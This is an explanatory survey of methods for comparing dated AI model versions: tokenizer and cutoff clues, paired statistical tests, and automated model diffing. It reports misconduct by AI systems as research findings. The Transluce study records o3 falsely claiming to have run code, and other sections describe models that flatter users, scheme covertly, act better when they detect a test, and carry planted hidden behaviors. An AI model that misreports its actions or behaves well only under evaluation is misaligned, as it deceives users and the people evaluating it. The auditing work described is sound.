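Recovering a full output is also harder on some of OpenAI's newest models, because OpenAI does not let users turn off reasoning on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. The recovery takes thousands of requests in which h has to stay the same, and hidden reasoning that varied between requests would change h.

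The best remaining candidates are probably older models that do not reason before answering. OpenAI's documentation lists GPT-4o snapshots from August and November 2024, which would make a natural pair if both still accept the two settings. A researcher would have to collect the outputs before OpenAI retires either snapshot. Researchers can no longer repeat the GPT-3.5 Turbo measurement, since OpenAI scheduled that snapshot's shutdown for October 23, 2026.

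### Similar outputs and shared ancestry

A researcher who can't recover the image might instead measure how similar the two versions' outputs are. *TokenPrint* (2026) tried this on 32 open models whose relationships are documented. Fine-tuned versions of the same base had an average similarity of 0.39, against 0.22 for models with no known relationship. But models that different teams had trained independently on identical data were even more similar, at 0.48.

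The scores are even closer in the comparison relevant to two versions from one developer. Models from the same developer that were related in some way other than a shared base scored 0.38, almost the same as those with a shared base. Correcting for shared vocabulary widened the gap, but only to 0.33 against 0.28. If the developer had pretrained June from scratch on March's data, the two versions could look at least as similar as two fine-tunes of one base.

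Some tests can identify ancestry more directly, but they need material that outsiders usually don't have. The method in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) separates fine-tuned descendants from models that only learned to imitate another model's outputs, but it requires the weights. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspected descendant but requires logits from the source model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) generally assumes full access to the base model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) requires at least part of the order in which the developer presented the training data. The developer could run any of these tests on March and June.

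### Token counts

APIs usually report how many tokens each prompt used, and these counts can reveal a new tokenizer. Developers normally choose the tokenizer before pretraining, because each row of the weight matrix W corresponds to a particular token. If the June version splits text differently from the March version, it probably has a new base model.

The raw counts are unreliable because they can include hidden instructions. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, gets around this by sending the same texts to two endpoints and subtracting one count from the other. If both endpoints use the same tokenizer and each adds a fixed hidden text, the difference is the same for every prompt:

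count A − count B = hidden tokens in A − hidden tokens in B

Xi applied the test to Ox Alpha, an anonymous model that appeared on OpenRouter in August 2026. It used exactly 75 more tokens than GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, on both short and long prompts. Three unrelated models also showed constant or nearly constant differences on short prompts, but the differences varied once Xi added longer texts, ranging from 69 to 77 for one model. A researcher therefore needs long prompts as well as short ones.

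Three days after Xi's analysis, Zhipu revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. The test had identified the right family, but GLM-5.3-Flash combines its predecessors' tokenizer with an entirely new architecture, so Zhipu almost certainly did not make it by fine-tuning the same base. This was Xi's only complete blind test, but one counterexample is enough to show that a shared tokenizer does not prove a shared base.

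A changed tokenizer is stronger evidence, though not proof, since the change could be superficial, like the one Chauvin and colleagues probably detected. Token counts can also help identify changes in the serving layer. If the June version always uses 40 more tokens than the March version, whatever the prompt, the developer may have added hidden instructions, which could be causing the flattery.

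### Knowledge cutoffs

A knowledge cutoff is the date after which events are largely or entirely missing from a model's training data. Developers often publish it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* gives December 1, 2025 as the cutoff for a snapshot dated April 23, 2026. An outsider can also estimate it by asking the model about events from successive months and noting where the correct answers stop. If a June version correctly answers questions about six months of news that the March version can't, a new pretraining run is an obvious explanation.

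But the developer could have moved the cutoff forward six months by continuing to pretrain March's base on recent text. The researcher could then correctly infer that the model had been trained on new text, but not that the developer had started again from scratch. The GPT-4o update that made the model more flattering included fresher data, although OpenAI presented it as an update to an existing model. Search tools and hidden prompts can also supply recent facts without training.

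An old cutoff can also be misleading. In the Ox Alpha case, a separate group concluded from knowledge questions that the model was built on the older GLM-5 checkpoint. After Zhipu's announcement contradicted that conclusion, Xi ranked this kind of evidence below token counts and published settings. Later training can also make a model's cutoff appear earlier than it is. If June's preference training rewarded caution, the model might decline to answer questions about recent events that it could have answered correctly.

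### Rarely trained tokens

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary hardly ever appear in its training text, so the model learns little about them and may fail to repeat them when asked. If the March and June versions fail on the same unusual tokens, they may have inherited the weakness from the same base model. This is more a line of reasoning than an established test.

A more exact version of the idea uses the image. Finlayson and colleagues point out that some tokens can never score highest, whatever the prompt, and that a researcher could identify them from the image. In the toy model with W = (1, 2, −3), "yes" is such a token, because "no" scores higher when h is positive and "maybe" scores higher when h is negative. Finding the same tokens ruled out in March and June would be suggestive, but it requires the outputs that newer APIs don't return.

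Two versions can also fail on the same tokens without sharing a base. If the developer pretrained June from scratch with March's tokenizer and much the same text, the same tokens would be rare again, and June would probably fail on many of them. Conversely, two versions of one base could fail on different tokens, because a few supervised fine-tuning examples containing those tokens could fix the failures in one version.

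### Declared context length

A model's context length, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, is easy to look up. A large increase might suggest a new base model, but a developer can also extend an existing model's context length with further training or limit it in the serving layer.

Ox Alpha's declared context length was 1,048,576 tokens while it was anonymous and 1,310,720 after its official release. Polaris Alpha, an anonymous preview of GPT-5.1, had a declared context length of 262,144 tokens, while OpenAI gave 400,000 for GPT-5.1. A researcher who relied on these numbers could have mistaken a preview and its final release for different models. OpenAI also says that context lengths differ across snapshots.

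Matching limits are also weak evidence. Of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalog at the time of Xi's analysis, 48 had the same declared context length as Ox Alpha, and six of those also had the same maximum output length. Such matches help identify an anonymous model, but March and June come from the same developer, which may give the same limits to every model it sells.

For the same reason, agreement among these clues is weaker evidence of a shared base model than it may seem. A developer that pretrains a new base may keep the old tokenizer, reuse most of the old training text and offer the same context length. The token counts, knowledge cutoff, rare-token failures and declared limits could then all match, even though the two versions have different base models.

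## Matched-prompt comparisons of dated versions

Anyone who can send prompts to both the March and June versions can compare their behavior, even if the API gives no information about the base model. A matched-prompt comparison measures how much a chosen trait changed and on which requests. Researchers have often also tried to infer what in training caused the change, with less success.

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the models had improved on some tasks and become substantially worse on others. It linked part of GPT-4's decline to a weaker ability to follow instructions, which describes the change more precisely but does not identify the training that caused it.

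### Designing the comparison

The researcher should fix the prompts before looking at the new version's answers. Prompts chosen because they produced a striking reply will exaggerate the change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows how much this can matter. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured the effect on unrelated traits. In a preliminary run across seven traits, one of the clearest changes was in self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources or power that its task doesn't require. The share of acceptable answers fell by about 18 percentage points. When Kaplan measured the trait again with newly written questions, it fell by 12.

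Both versions need the same system prompt, temperature, tools, length limit and reasoning setting. Turning reasoning on can hide a change almost completely. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical answers, three-quarters of them harmful. With reasoning on, it gave acceptable answers to the self-interest questions only 1.2 points less often than a copy trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the gap between the same two models was 30.4 points. Even replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler text seemed to hide part of the gap.

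A researcher should test both versions at every reasoning setting they share. When a model doesn't let users turn reasoning off, as with GPT-6 Astra, a finding of no change is weaker evidence than it seems.

The two versions should also answer on the same days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports on models that answered the same political questions repeatedly in the weeks before the US midterm elections. Every model's answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. On questions about presidential actions, the scores from four of the model settings differed on average by 0.46 to 0.62 points from their own scores 25 days earlier. They differed from other models' scores on the same day by 0.67 to 0.88 points. Some of the 25-day difference is ordinary variation between runs, and the election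 may have added to it. But a researcher who compared an older version's saved answers with a newer version's later answers would have counted all of it as a difference between versions.

Asking each question more than once also helps. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) separates the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions from the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the model's answers. Repeated sampling reduces only the second kind, while adding new questions reduces both. In the paper's worked example, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

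Setting the temperature to zero would also make the answers more consistent, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behavior under study. A model that gives a flattering answer 60% of the time at its usual temperature might give it every time at zero.

Researchers then usually have another language model judge which answers show the trait. The judge should receive the answers in random order, without the version names. OpenAI did something similar with human testers before it released o3. It showed them answers from GPT-4o, o1, o3 and o4-mini side by side, with the models anonymized, and asked which was the least safe.

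Kaplan reasonably argues that a grader's biases cancel out if they affect both versions equally, but they don't cancel out if the new version's style triggers them more often. For example, a grader that mistakes exclamation marks for flattery would report more flattery in a version that merely uses more of them. People should therefore check the grader by labeling some answers without seeing its labels. Kaplan and an AI assistant did this for a sample of 60 replies, and the grader agreed with them on 96% of those that took a clear position.

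### A worked example

In an invented test, a researcher sends 500 coding requests to both versions, once each, with no tool for running code. The March version falsely claims to have run code in 60 replies and the June version in 105. The results for each request are:

| | June makes a false claim | June does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March makes a false claim | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| March does not | 70 | 370 | 440 |
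| Total | 105 | 395 | 500 |

McNemar's test uses only the 95 requests on which the versions differ. If both versions were equally prone to false claims, about half of these requests would change in each direction. Instead, 70 changed for the worse and 25 for the better. The test statistic is:

(70 − 25)² / (70 + 25) = 2,025 / 95 = 21.3

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 21.3 or more about four times in a million. The model-comparison software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses a slightly more cautious formula that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That would give 20.4, which leads to the same conclusion.

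The rate of false claims rose by 9 points, from 12% to 21%. Miller recommends calculating the uncertainty from the differences on each question:

standard error = √[95/500 − (45/500)²] / √500 ≈ 1.9 points

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 5.3 to 12.7 points. If the researcher ignored the pairing, the standard error would be 2.3 points. Pairing lowers the standard error because some requests make both versions more likely to make false claims, and comparing answers to the same request removes that shared variation.

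The smallest change a test will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.3 points here. This test would miss a real change of three points more often than not, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't mean nothing changed. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many requests.

These calculations assume 500 separate requests. Ten rewordings of each of 50 requests would give less information, because answers to rewordings tend to be alike. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping on one reading test made the standard error look about a third of its true size. Repeated answers to the same request cause the same problem, so the researcher can average them for each request and then compare the averages.

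Testing many traits also raises the risk of false alarms. If none of 20 independent traits has changed, testing each at a 5% threshold gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The invented result would pass easily. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes.

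Chandrahas applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons to published scores for nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ranking the models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

The researcher can also compare two samples from the March version. If they differed by several points, the researcher would have reason to doubt the 9-point gap between March and June. Kaplan took two samples from each of 40 model setups and found a significant difference on the self-interest questions in two setups, as expected with a 5% false-alarm rate.

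If the invented result passes these checks, it shows that the June version, under those settings, makes more false claims on requests of that kind. It doesn't identify which training stage caused the increase, because several changes could have produced the same table and the same figure of 21.3. New example responses might have described running code, human raters might have preferred answers that sounded tested, or a reward for correct solutions might not have depended on how the model said it found them.

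The researcher can still use the 70 requests that changed for the worse to decide what to test next. If most of them involve long calculations, the June version may be claiming to run code when it can't work out the answer another way. The researcher would need new prompts to test that idea, because it came from the original ones.

### False claims about running code

In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce studied this trait in real models. Its report, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, describes conversations in which o3 claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken. In one, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer.

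Transluce then compared dated versions of five OpenAI models: three reasoning models (o3, o1 and o3-mini) and two GPT models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o). Another language model played the user and tried to draw out false claims. For each model, Transluce collected 400 zero-shot conversations, in which the simulated user had only instructions, and 500 few-shot conversations (2,000 for o3), in which it also had examples to follow. False claims about using code were more common in the reasoning models than in the GPT models.

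The larger sample made o3's rate more precise but did not bias it upward. At a true rate of 10%, the standard error would be 1.3 points with 500 conversations and 0.7 with 2,000. The simulated user was looking for false claims, so the rates don't estimate how often ordinary users would encounter one. The simulated user also adapted to each model's replies, so the conversations were similar in kind but not matched message by message.

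Transluce suggested that outcome-based reinforcement learning might be responsible. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not penalize a false account of how the model reached it. A model that bluffs when it can't solve a problem will occasionally be right, and training will then reinforce the bluff. This explanation fits the difference between the two groups, since OpenAI trains its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning. But comparing GPT-4o with o3 does not isolate the effect of that training, because the models may also differ in their base models, the example responses they were trained on, and their preference training. Any of these could contribute to the gap.

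Transluce's other main explanation is that o-series models lose access to their earlier reasoning. These models reason in hidden text before they answer, and OpenAI removes that text from the conversation before the next turn. If the user then asks how the model found its answer, the model may invent plausible steps. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o have no hidden reasoning to lose, so this explanation also fits the difference between the groups.

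Discarded reasoning can explain false claims only in later replies, because the model still has its reasoning when it writes the first one. A researcher could therefore count the false claims in first replies separately. Another test would ask for the answer and an account of the method in the same message. If false claims became rare when the model still had its reasoning, OpenAI could reduce them without new training by keeping the reasoning in the conversation.

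A rival explanation is that the test had switched off the models' tools. OpenAI describes o3 as using Python and web browsing while it reasons. A model that has learned to run code and report the result might keep writing such reports when it can't run anything, so reports that would have been true in training would be false in the test.

The missing tools probably don't explain the whole difference. GPT-4o could also run Python in ChatGPT, yet it made fewer false claims than the o-series models. OpenAI presented full tool use as a feature of o3 and o4-mini, but Transluce also found the problem in the older o1 and o3-mini. The explanation remains plausible for o3, which may have used tools much more during training.

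An outsider could test it by running the same requests under three conditions:

1. The model has no code tool, and the prompt doesn't mention one.
2. The model has no code tool, and the system prompt states that it cannot run code.
3. The model has a working Python tool.

If the false claims disappeared in the second condition, confusion about the missing tool would be the most likely cause. If they persisted, a learned tendency to bluff would become more plausible. The researcher still wouldn't know whether the model had learned to bluff from rewards or from example responses, because no outsider has a version of o3 trained without the reinforcement learning.

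### Wrong answers about people

A related change appears in PersonQA, the test of facts about people on which o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1. OpenAI also published the rates of correct answers and the results for o4-mini. The last column below is the remainder, on the assumption that both rates are shares of all questions:

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
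| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. A higher hallucination rate can therefore come from a model's size, even if the training recipe is much the same.

The difference between o1 and o3 is harder to explain. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, which matches the table, where the remainder falls by 29 points while correct answers rise by 12 and hallucinated ones by 17. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions o1 attempted, about 59% of its additional answers were wrong (17/29). More frequent guessing could therefore account for the entire rise in hallucinations.

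The totals would also fit if o3 got worse at some questions that o1 had answered correctly and better at others. Paired results would help to distinguish the two explanations. If nearly all of o3's new errors were on questions that o1 had declined to answer, guessing would be the better description. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,000 short factual questions, o1 left a smaller share unanswered, and o3's hallucination rate was only 7 points higher than o1's (51% versus 44%).

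Outcome-based reinforcement learning could encourage guessing if it penalized wrong answers no more than declining to answer. New example responses with fewer admissions of ignorance could also encourage guessing. The use of reinforcement learning can't by itself explain the rise, because o1 was trained with it too. For reinforcement learning to be the cause, OpenAI must have changed the rewards, the questions or the amount of training, and the PersonQA scores don't show whether it did.

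Version names also matter here because OpenAI took its comparison figures for models such as o1 from their latest versions, and warned that these figures might differ slightly from those it published at launch.

### Political answers across GPT versions

In *"Turning right"?*, Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025) studied political change in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from authoritarian to libertarian. The test has 62 questions, and the team repeated it more than 3,000 times with each model (Desmarais, 2025, *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds*). They used three accounts, kept the default randomness setting and prevented earlier answers from influencing later ones (Hedrih, 2025, *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*).

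All the models fell in the libertarian-left part of the chart, but newer versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were further right than older ones. This shift is unlikely to be due to chance, because the models were sampled repeatedly. The causes Liu and colleagues proposed for it are much less certain.

They suggested that OpenAI might have changed its training data, but also concluded, in a passage Hedrih quotes, that the shifts "were not directly linked to changes in training datasets". An outside study can't establish or rule out such a link, because the training data are private.

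Another proposed cause was contact with users. GPT-3.5 had more user interactions than GPT-4, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT’s Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds*, and it also shifted further. But a comparison of two models can't establish a relationship between use and political change, especially when they differ in size, age and training. The proposed mechanism is also doubtful. Desmarais quotes the claim that such models "continually learn and adapt based on user feedback", but the weights of a pinned snapshot don't change as people chat with it. Users' opinions can affect a later version only if the developer trains on their conversations or ratings, so any effect would depend on how OpenAI used that material rather than on how many conversations took place.

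Liu and colleagues also wrote that they had controlled for user interaction. Their separate sessions prevented one test answer from affecting the next, but could not remove the influence of user conversations or ratings that OpenAI had already used in training.

Another candidate is new moderation filters, which would change only the serving layer. The team's last suggestion was "emergent behaviors", meaning unintended patterns that the developers can't explain. A comparison can't test this suggestion because it doesn't predict which questions or versions should be affected.

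Later studies support the finding that newer versions lean less to the left. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) used dated identifiers to compare GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Across 4,000 answers, the newer models appeared less left-leaning, although they still produced progressive personality profiles. *Changing Tunes* tracked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks, using 200 political questions each week. It found a small rightward drift that often coincided with new releases. New weights explain that timing better than gradual learning from conversations does, though a release can also bring new filters or hidden instructions.

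Questionnaire scores can also give a wrong picture of what changed. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Timoneda instead used scripted conversations in which simulated users revealed their politics, asked about abortion, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. He ran the same scripts on xAI's Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, with 50 conversations for each political identity. A grader scored the answers from 0 (strongly against abortion) to 10.

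The averages were similar when refusals were counted as a neutral 5, at 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, but the answers that took a position were very different. After the second request for a direct answer, Grok 3's answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative users, so it gave people on both sides the answers they probably wanted. Grok 4.3 no longer did this for strongly liberal users, who received answers averaging between 3.9 and 4.7 at each stage of the conversation, but its answers to strongly conservative users still averaged 0.83.

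Timoneda concludes that Grok's behavior changed between releases but that the data don't show why. The new pattern matches Elon Musk's public statements, which is weak evidence of what xAI intended and no evidence of which training stage produced the change. The five months between the tests add some uncertainty. Timoneda can't repeat the comparison with both versions on the same day because Grok 3 is no longer available.

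*Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation* (2024) tries to narrow down the causes of bias by comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in several languages. It attributes bias that is consistent across both versions to the training data, and an additional "algorithmic" bias to later correction. On abortion, GPT-4 gave more liberal answers than GPT-3.5 in every language tested. When asked in Spanish about Catalan independence, GPT-4 said about 17% of the time that the decision belonged solely to Spain's central government.

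Differences between languages are useful evidence because, during pretraining, a model learns much of what people write in each language. But comparing versions can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of later stages unless we know which stages OpenAI changed. If GPT-4's base model was trained on different text, that could have made its answers more liberal in every language. A bias could also persist across both versions because OpenAI gave them similar preference training.

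### When models recognize a test

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. If the June version detects tests more often than the March version, a trait can appear to improve even though ordinary users see no difference.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that the share of tests in which a model reasoned about being evaluated rose from about 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI reinforcement learning run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by an Apollo researcher, also gives 20.6% for an experimental reinforcement learning run, but the talk's published summary attributes a starting figure of 1–2% to Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7. In a later post, OpenAI reported that this kind of reasoning increased during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models.

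For an invented illustration, take two versions that both flatter ordinary users 35% of the time but only 5% of the time when they recognize a test. If the March version recognizes 2% of the test prompts and the June version 20.6%, their measured rates will be:

March: (0.98 × 35%) + (0.02 × 5%) = 34.4%

June: (0.794 × 35%) + (0.206 × 5%) = 28.8%

The test shows flattery falling by almost 6 points, although both versions treat ordinary users the same way. A researcher might attribute the fall to new preference training, when the cause was reinforcement learning that made the model better at recognizing tests. Better test recognition could also hide a real increase in flattery.

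Test recognition appears to affect some behavior. The September 2025 study looked at scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Special training reduced deceptive behavior in models such as o3 and o4-mini from around 13% to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*. The researchers also found that recognizing a test caused models to scheme less, so part of the improvement may have been confined to tests. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it.

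The effect may not extend to every trait or model. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested.

A researcher can reduce the risk by using real users' requests, with their permission, instead of neat questions written for a test. The researcher can also rate how much each prompt resembles a test and check whether the change appears only in the most test-like ones. Kaplan had two language models rate the prompts this way and found that the most test-like questions showed no less change than the others. That makes test recognition a less likely explanation for Kaplan's results, though Kaplan doesn't rule it out.

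Multi-step agentic tasks provide another check. Kaplan describes an experiment in which a model learned to cheat on its training rewards and then received further safety training on chat prompts. Afterward, it looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Comparing the March and June versions only on chat prompts could miss a difference of that kind.

Counting how often each version's reasoning mentions being tested would be more direct, but outsiders can't do this when the developer of a closed model hides its reasoning. Even the developer's count could be too low, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

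## Automated searches for unexpected differences between versions

A matched-prompt comparison can reveal changes only in traits the researcher chose to measure. If the June version had also begun to end every story with a moral, a test for flattery would miss it. Model diffing searches for differences between two models without specifying the traits in advance. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares model diffing to the tools programmers use to review an update, which show only the lines that changed. The comparison is loose because two versions of a model give differently worded answers to almost every prompt, so the search has to separate lasting tendencies from ordinary variation.

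*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) is the forerunner of the current black-box methods. GPT-4o receives small batches of prompts with both models' answers and proposes axes on which the answers differ, such as formal to friendly. Two other language models then judge which answer ranks higher on each axis. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as a tie. The system drops axes on which the judges rarely agree or which barely separate the models. GPT-4o then proposes new axes using the pairs that the remaining axes fail to tell apart. On real conversations with Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, the resulting axes identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time.

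Dunlap and colleagues also ran VibeCheck on human and GPT-3.5 answers that 200 annotators had already compared. VibeCheck found most of the differences the annotators had listed, but it missed that GPT-3.5 may fabricate facts. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses in the GPT model that proposed the axes. A language model that can't detect an invented citation is unlikely to list fabrication as a difference.

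### The language-model pipeline

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach and compared it with a method based on sparse autoencoders. They collected one answer from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and chatbots. Their language-model pipeline then works in four steps.

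1. Extract differences. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with both answers and lists how the answers differ, noting which model shows each property more strongly.
2. Cluster. The program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same kind of difference. It converts each description into an embedding and groups those that lie close together.
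3. Summarize. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes one testable hypothesis for each cluster, such as "gives short answers".
4. Assign direction. The program restores the names and counts how many descriptions in the cluster point to each model. The majority decides the direction, and the program discards clusters with a majority below 65%.

Suppose that 80 descriptions in one cluster are about praise, and 60 of them name the June version. That is a 75% majority, so the program keeps the hypothesis that June praises users more. If only 48 had named June, the majority would have been 60%, and the program would have dropped the cluster.

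### The sparse-autoencoder pipeline

As a language model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each number contributes to many concepts, so the numbers are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. It is trained to keep enough information to rebuild the original list while using few nonzero entries. Each entry, called a feature, tends to correspond to something recognizable, such as dogs, legal language or an apology.

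An SAE normally requires access to a model's internals, which closed models don't allow. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, get around this by passing the closed models' finished answers through an open "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose SAE has 65,536 features. The features describe the text as the reader represents it and give no view of the inside of the closed model. The steps are:

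1. The reader processes every answer, and the program records which features became active anywhere in it.
2. For each feature, the program subtracts the share of one model's answers that activated it from the share of the other's.
3. A language model writes new labels for the features with the largest gaps, using examples of text that does and does not activate them.
4. A language model summarizes the labeled features as hypotheses.

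If a feature for compliments were active in 300 of the March version's 1,000 answers and 450 of the June version's 1,000, the gap would be 15 percentage points. Kempf and colleagues also gave the reader the prompt, because the meaning of an answer like "Yes, go ahead" depends on whether the question was about a walk or a weapon.

Jiang and colleagues applied the method to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Each generation acknowledged trade-offs more often than the last, and starting with GPT-4.1, the models offered personalized follow-ups. Newer models were also more likely to treat objects as people when asked to play a character, and GPT-5 did so almost every time. A researcher using a fixed list of tests would probably not have thought to measure how often models treat objects as people.

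### Testing the hypotheses on new prompts

A fluent description of a difference can be wrong, so Kempf and colleagues tested each hypothesis on 500 held-out prompts, which the search had not used. A judge model read the hypothesis and both answers, without knowing which model the hypothesis referred to, and chose the first answer, the second or neither. Two measures summarize its choices:

frequency = pairs in which the judge chose an answer / all pairs

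accuracy = pairs in which it chose the predicted model's answer / pairs in which it chose an answer

They used both pipelines to compare the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview dated September 2025. The preview used more tables, headings and mathematical notation, while the stable version wrote in a more continuous, conversational style. Google had not documented these differences. The language-model pipeline's hypothesis about tables applied to 57 of the 500 pairs (a frequency of 11.4%), and the judge chose the preview in 55 of those (an accuracy of 96.5%).

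Kempf and colleagues counted tables without a judge, which is easy to do. The share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview. The share containing equations in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

The two pipelines described the same change at different levels of abstraction. The language-model pipeline reported that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE pipeline reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in Markdown. The SAE pipeline's description is easier to check but harder to connect with what a developer might have wanted.

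Most of the hypotheses about Gemini were less reliable than the one about tables. Their average accuracy was 63.4% for the language-model pipeline and 72.3% for the SAE pipeline, where guessing would give about 50%. Both pipelines averaged more than 87% on models that researchers had fine-tuned to behave differently. Two releases of one product probably differ more subtly than those models do, so a researcher comparing a March release with a June one should expect many weak tendencies and few clear ones.

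### Planted behaviors and rare ones

Accuracy on held-out prompts shows whether a reported difference is real, but not how many differences the search missed. To measure that, researchers use model organisms, which are models trained to have a known behavior.

The organisms that Kempf and colleagues tested included a small Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which makes it give harmful advice on other subjects too. Both pipelines detected the harmful advice. The language-model pipeline's hypothesis, that the model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of 500 pairs. The same pipeline also found that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens against 496 for the original. That hypothesis had an accuracy of 94.2% and a frequency of 82.6%.

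These two results show why it helps to report frequency and accuracy separately. Earlier work had used a single score, which Kempf and colleagues show is equivalent to:

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Short answers score 0.73 by this formula and harmful advice scores 0.03, so a researcher who read only the top of the list would learn about the short answers and could miss the harmful advice.

The other organism was a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither pipeline found the assumption. Both reported that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive.

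Kempf and colleagues then investigated why. The fine-tuning had worked, since the model assumed a female user when asked what to wear to a wedding. But a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to elicit this assumption. When the team collected 200 answers to each of these from both models, fewer than 7% assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A further test on 513 of the most suitable prompts, drawn from almost 20,000, gave the same result. The judge was also inconsistent, classifying one answer that advised modest dress "especially for women" as assuming a female user and another with nearly the same wording as neutral. Because the two models' answers to these prompts barely differed, a better method of analyzing them would not have helped.

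A search could miss the flattery in the invented June version for a similar reason. Suppose 20 of 1,000 general prompts ask for feedback on the user's own work. At the rates users measured, the March version would flatter in four of those answers and the June version in seven. Three extra flattering answers are unlikely to form a cluster. With 1,000 requests for feedback, the counts would be 200 and 350, a difference that would be easy to detect. The choice of prompts therefore partly determines which traits a search can find, even though the researcher never names a trait to look for.

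Very rare behaviors are even harder to detect. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, notes that standard evaluations often miss behaviors that appear only occasionally, and that users then discover them after release. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that makes such behaviors more visible by comparing the scores a fine-tuned model and a reference model give each token and amplifying the difference. This brings out tokens that the fine-tuned model would almost never choose in normal use. The method requires token scores, which few of the newest closed models return.

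### Agents that write their own prompts

A researcher can let a language model choose prompts during the search instead of trying to choose better ones in advance. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described "diffing agents" that do this. Each run starts from one of 50 seed prompts, such as a request for a haiku or for the capital of Australia. Over at most 10 turns, the agent writes new prompts, requests up to five answers per prompt from both models, and looks for a pattern. It sees the models' answers but not their reasoning. The team instructs it to assume that the models are identical, to look for prompts that contradict its own hypothesis, and to report no difference if the evidence is weak.

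The team first gave the agent two copies of the same model, and the agent rarely claimed to find a difference. The team expects that having a separate agent check each claim would further reduce false alarms.

The next test used secret instructions that combined seven triggers, such as a prompt that mentions an animal, with three behaviors, such as replying in French. A program added the instruction only when the trigger was present, so that the model would otherwise behave normally. A report could earn half a point for identifying the trigger and half for identifying the behavior. In one run, the instruction was to answer in French whenever the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent reported that the model answered short English prompts in French and switched to English at around 180 characters, and this report earned full marks.

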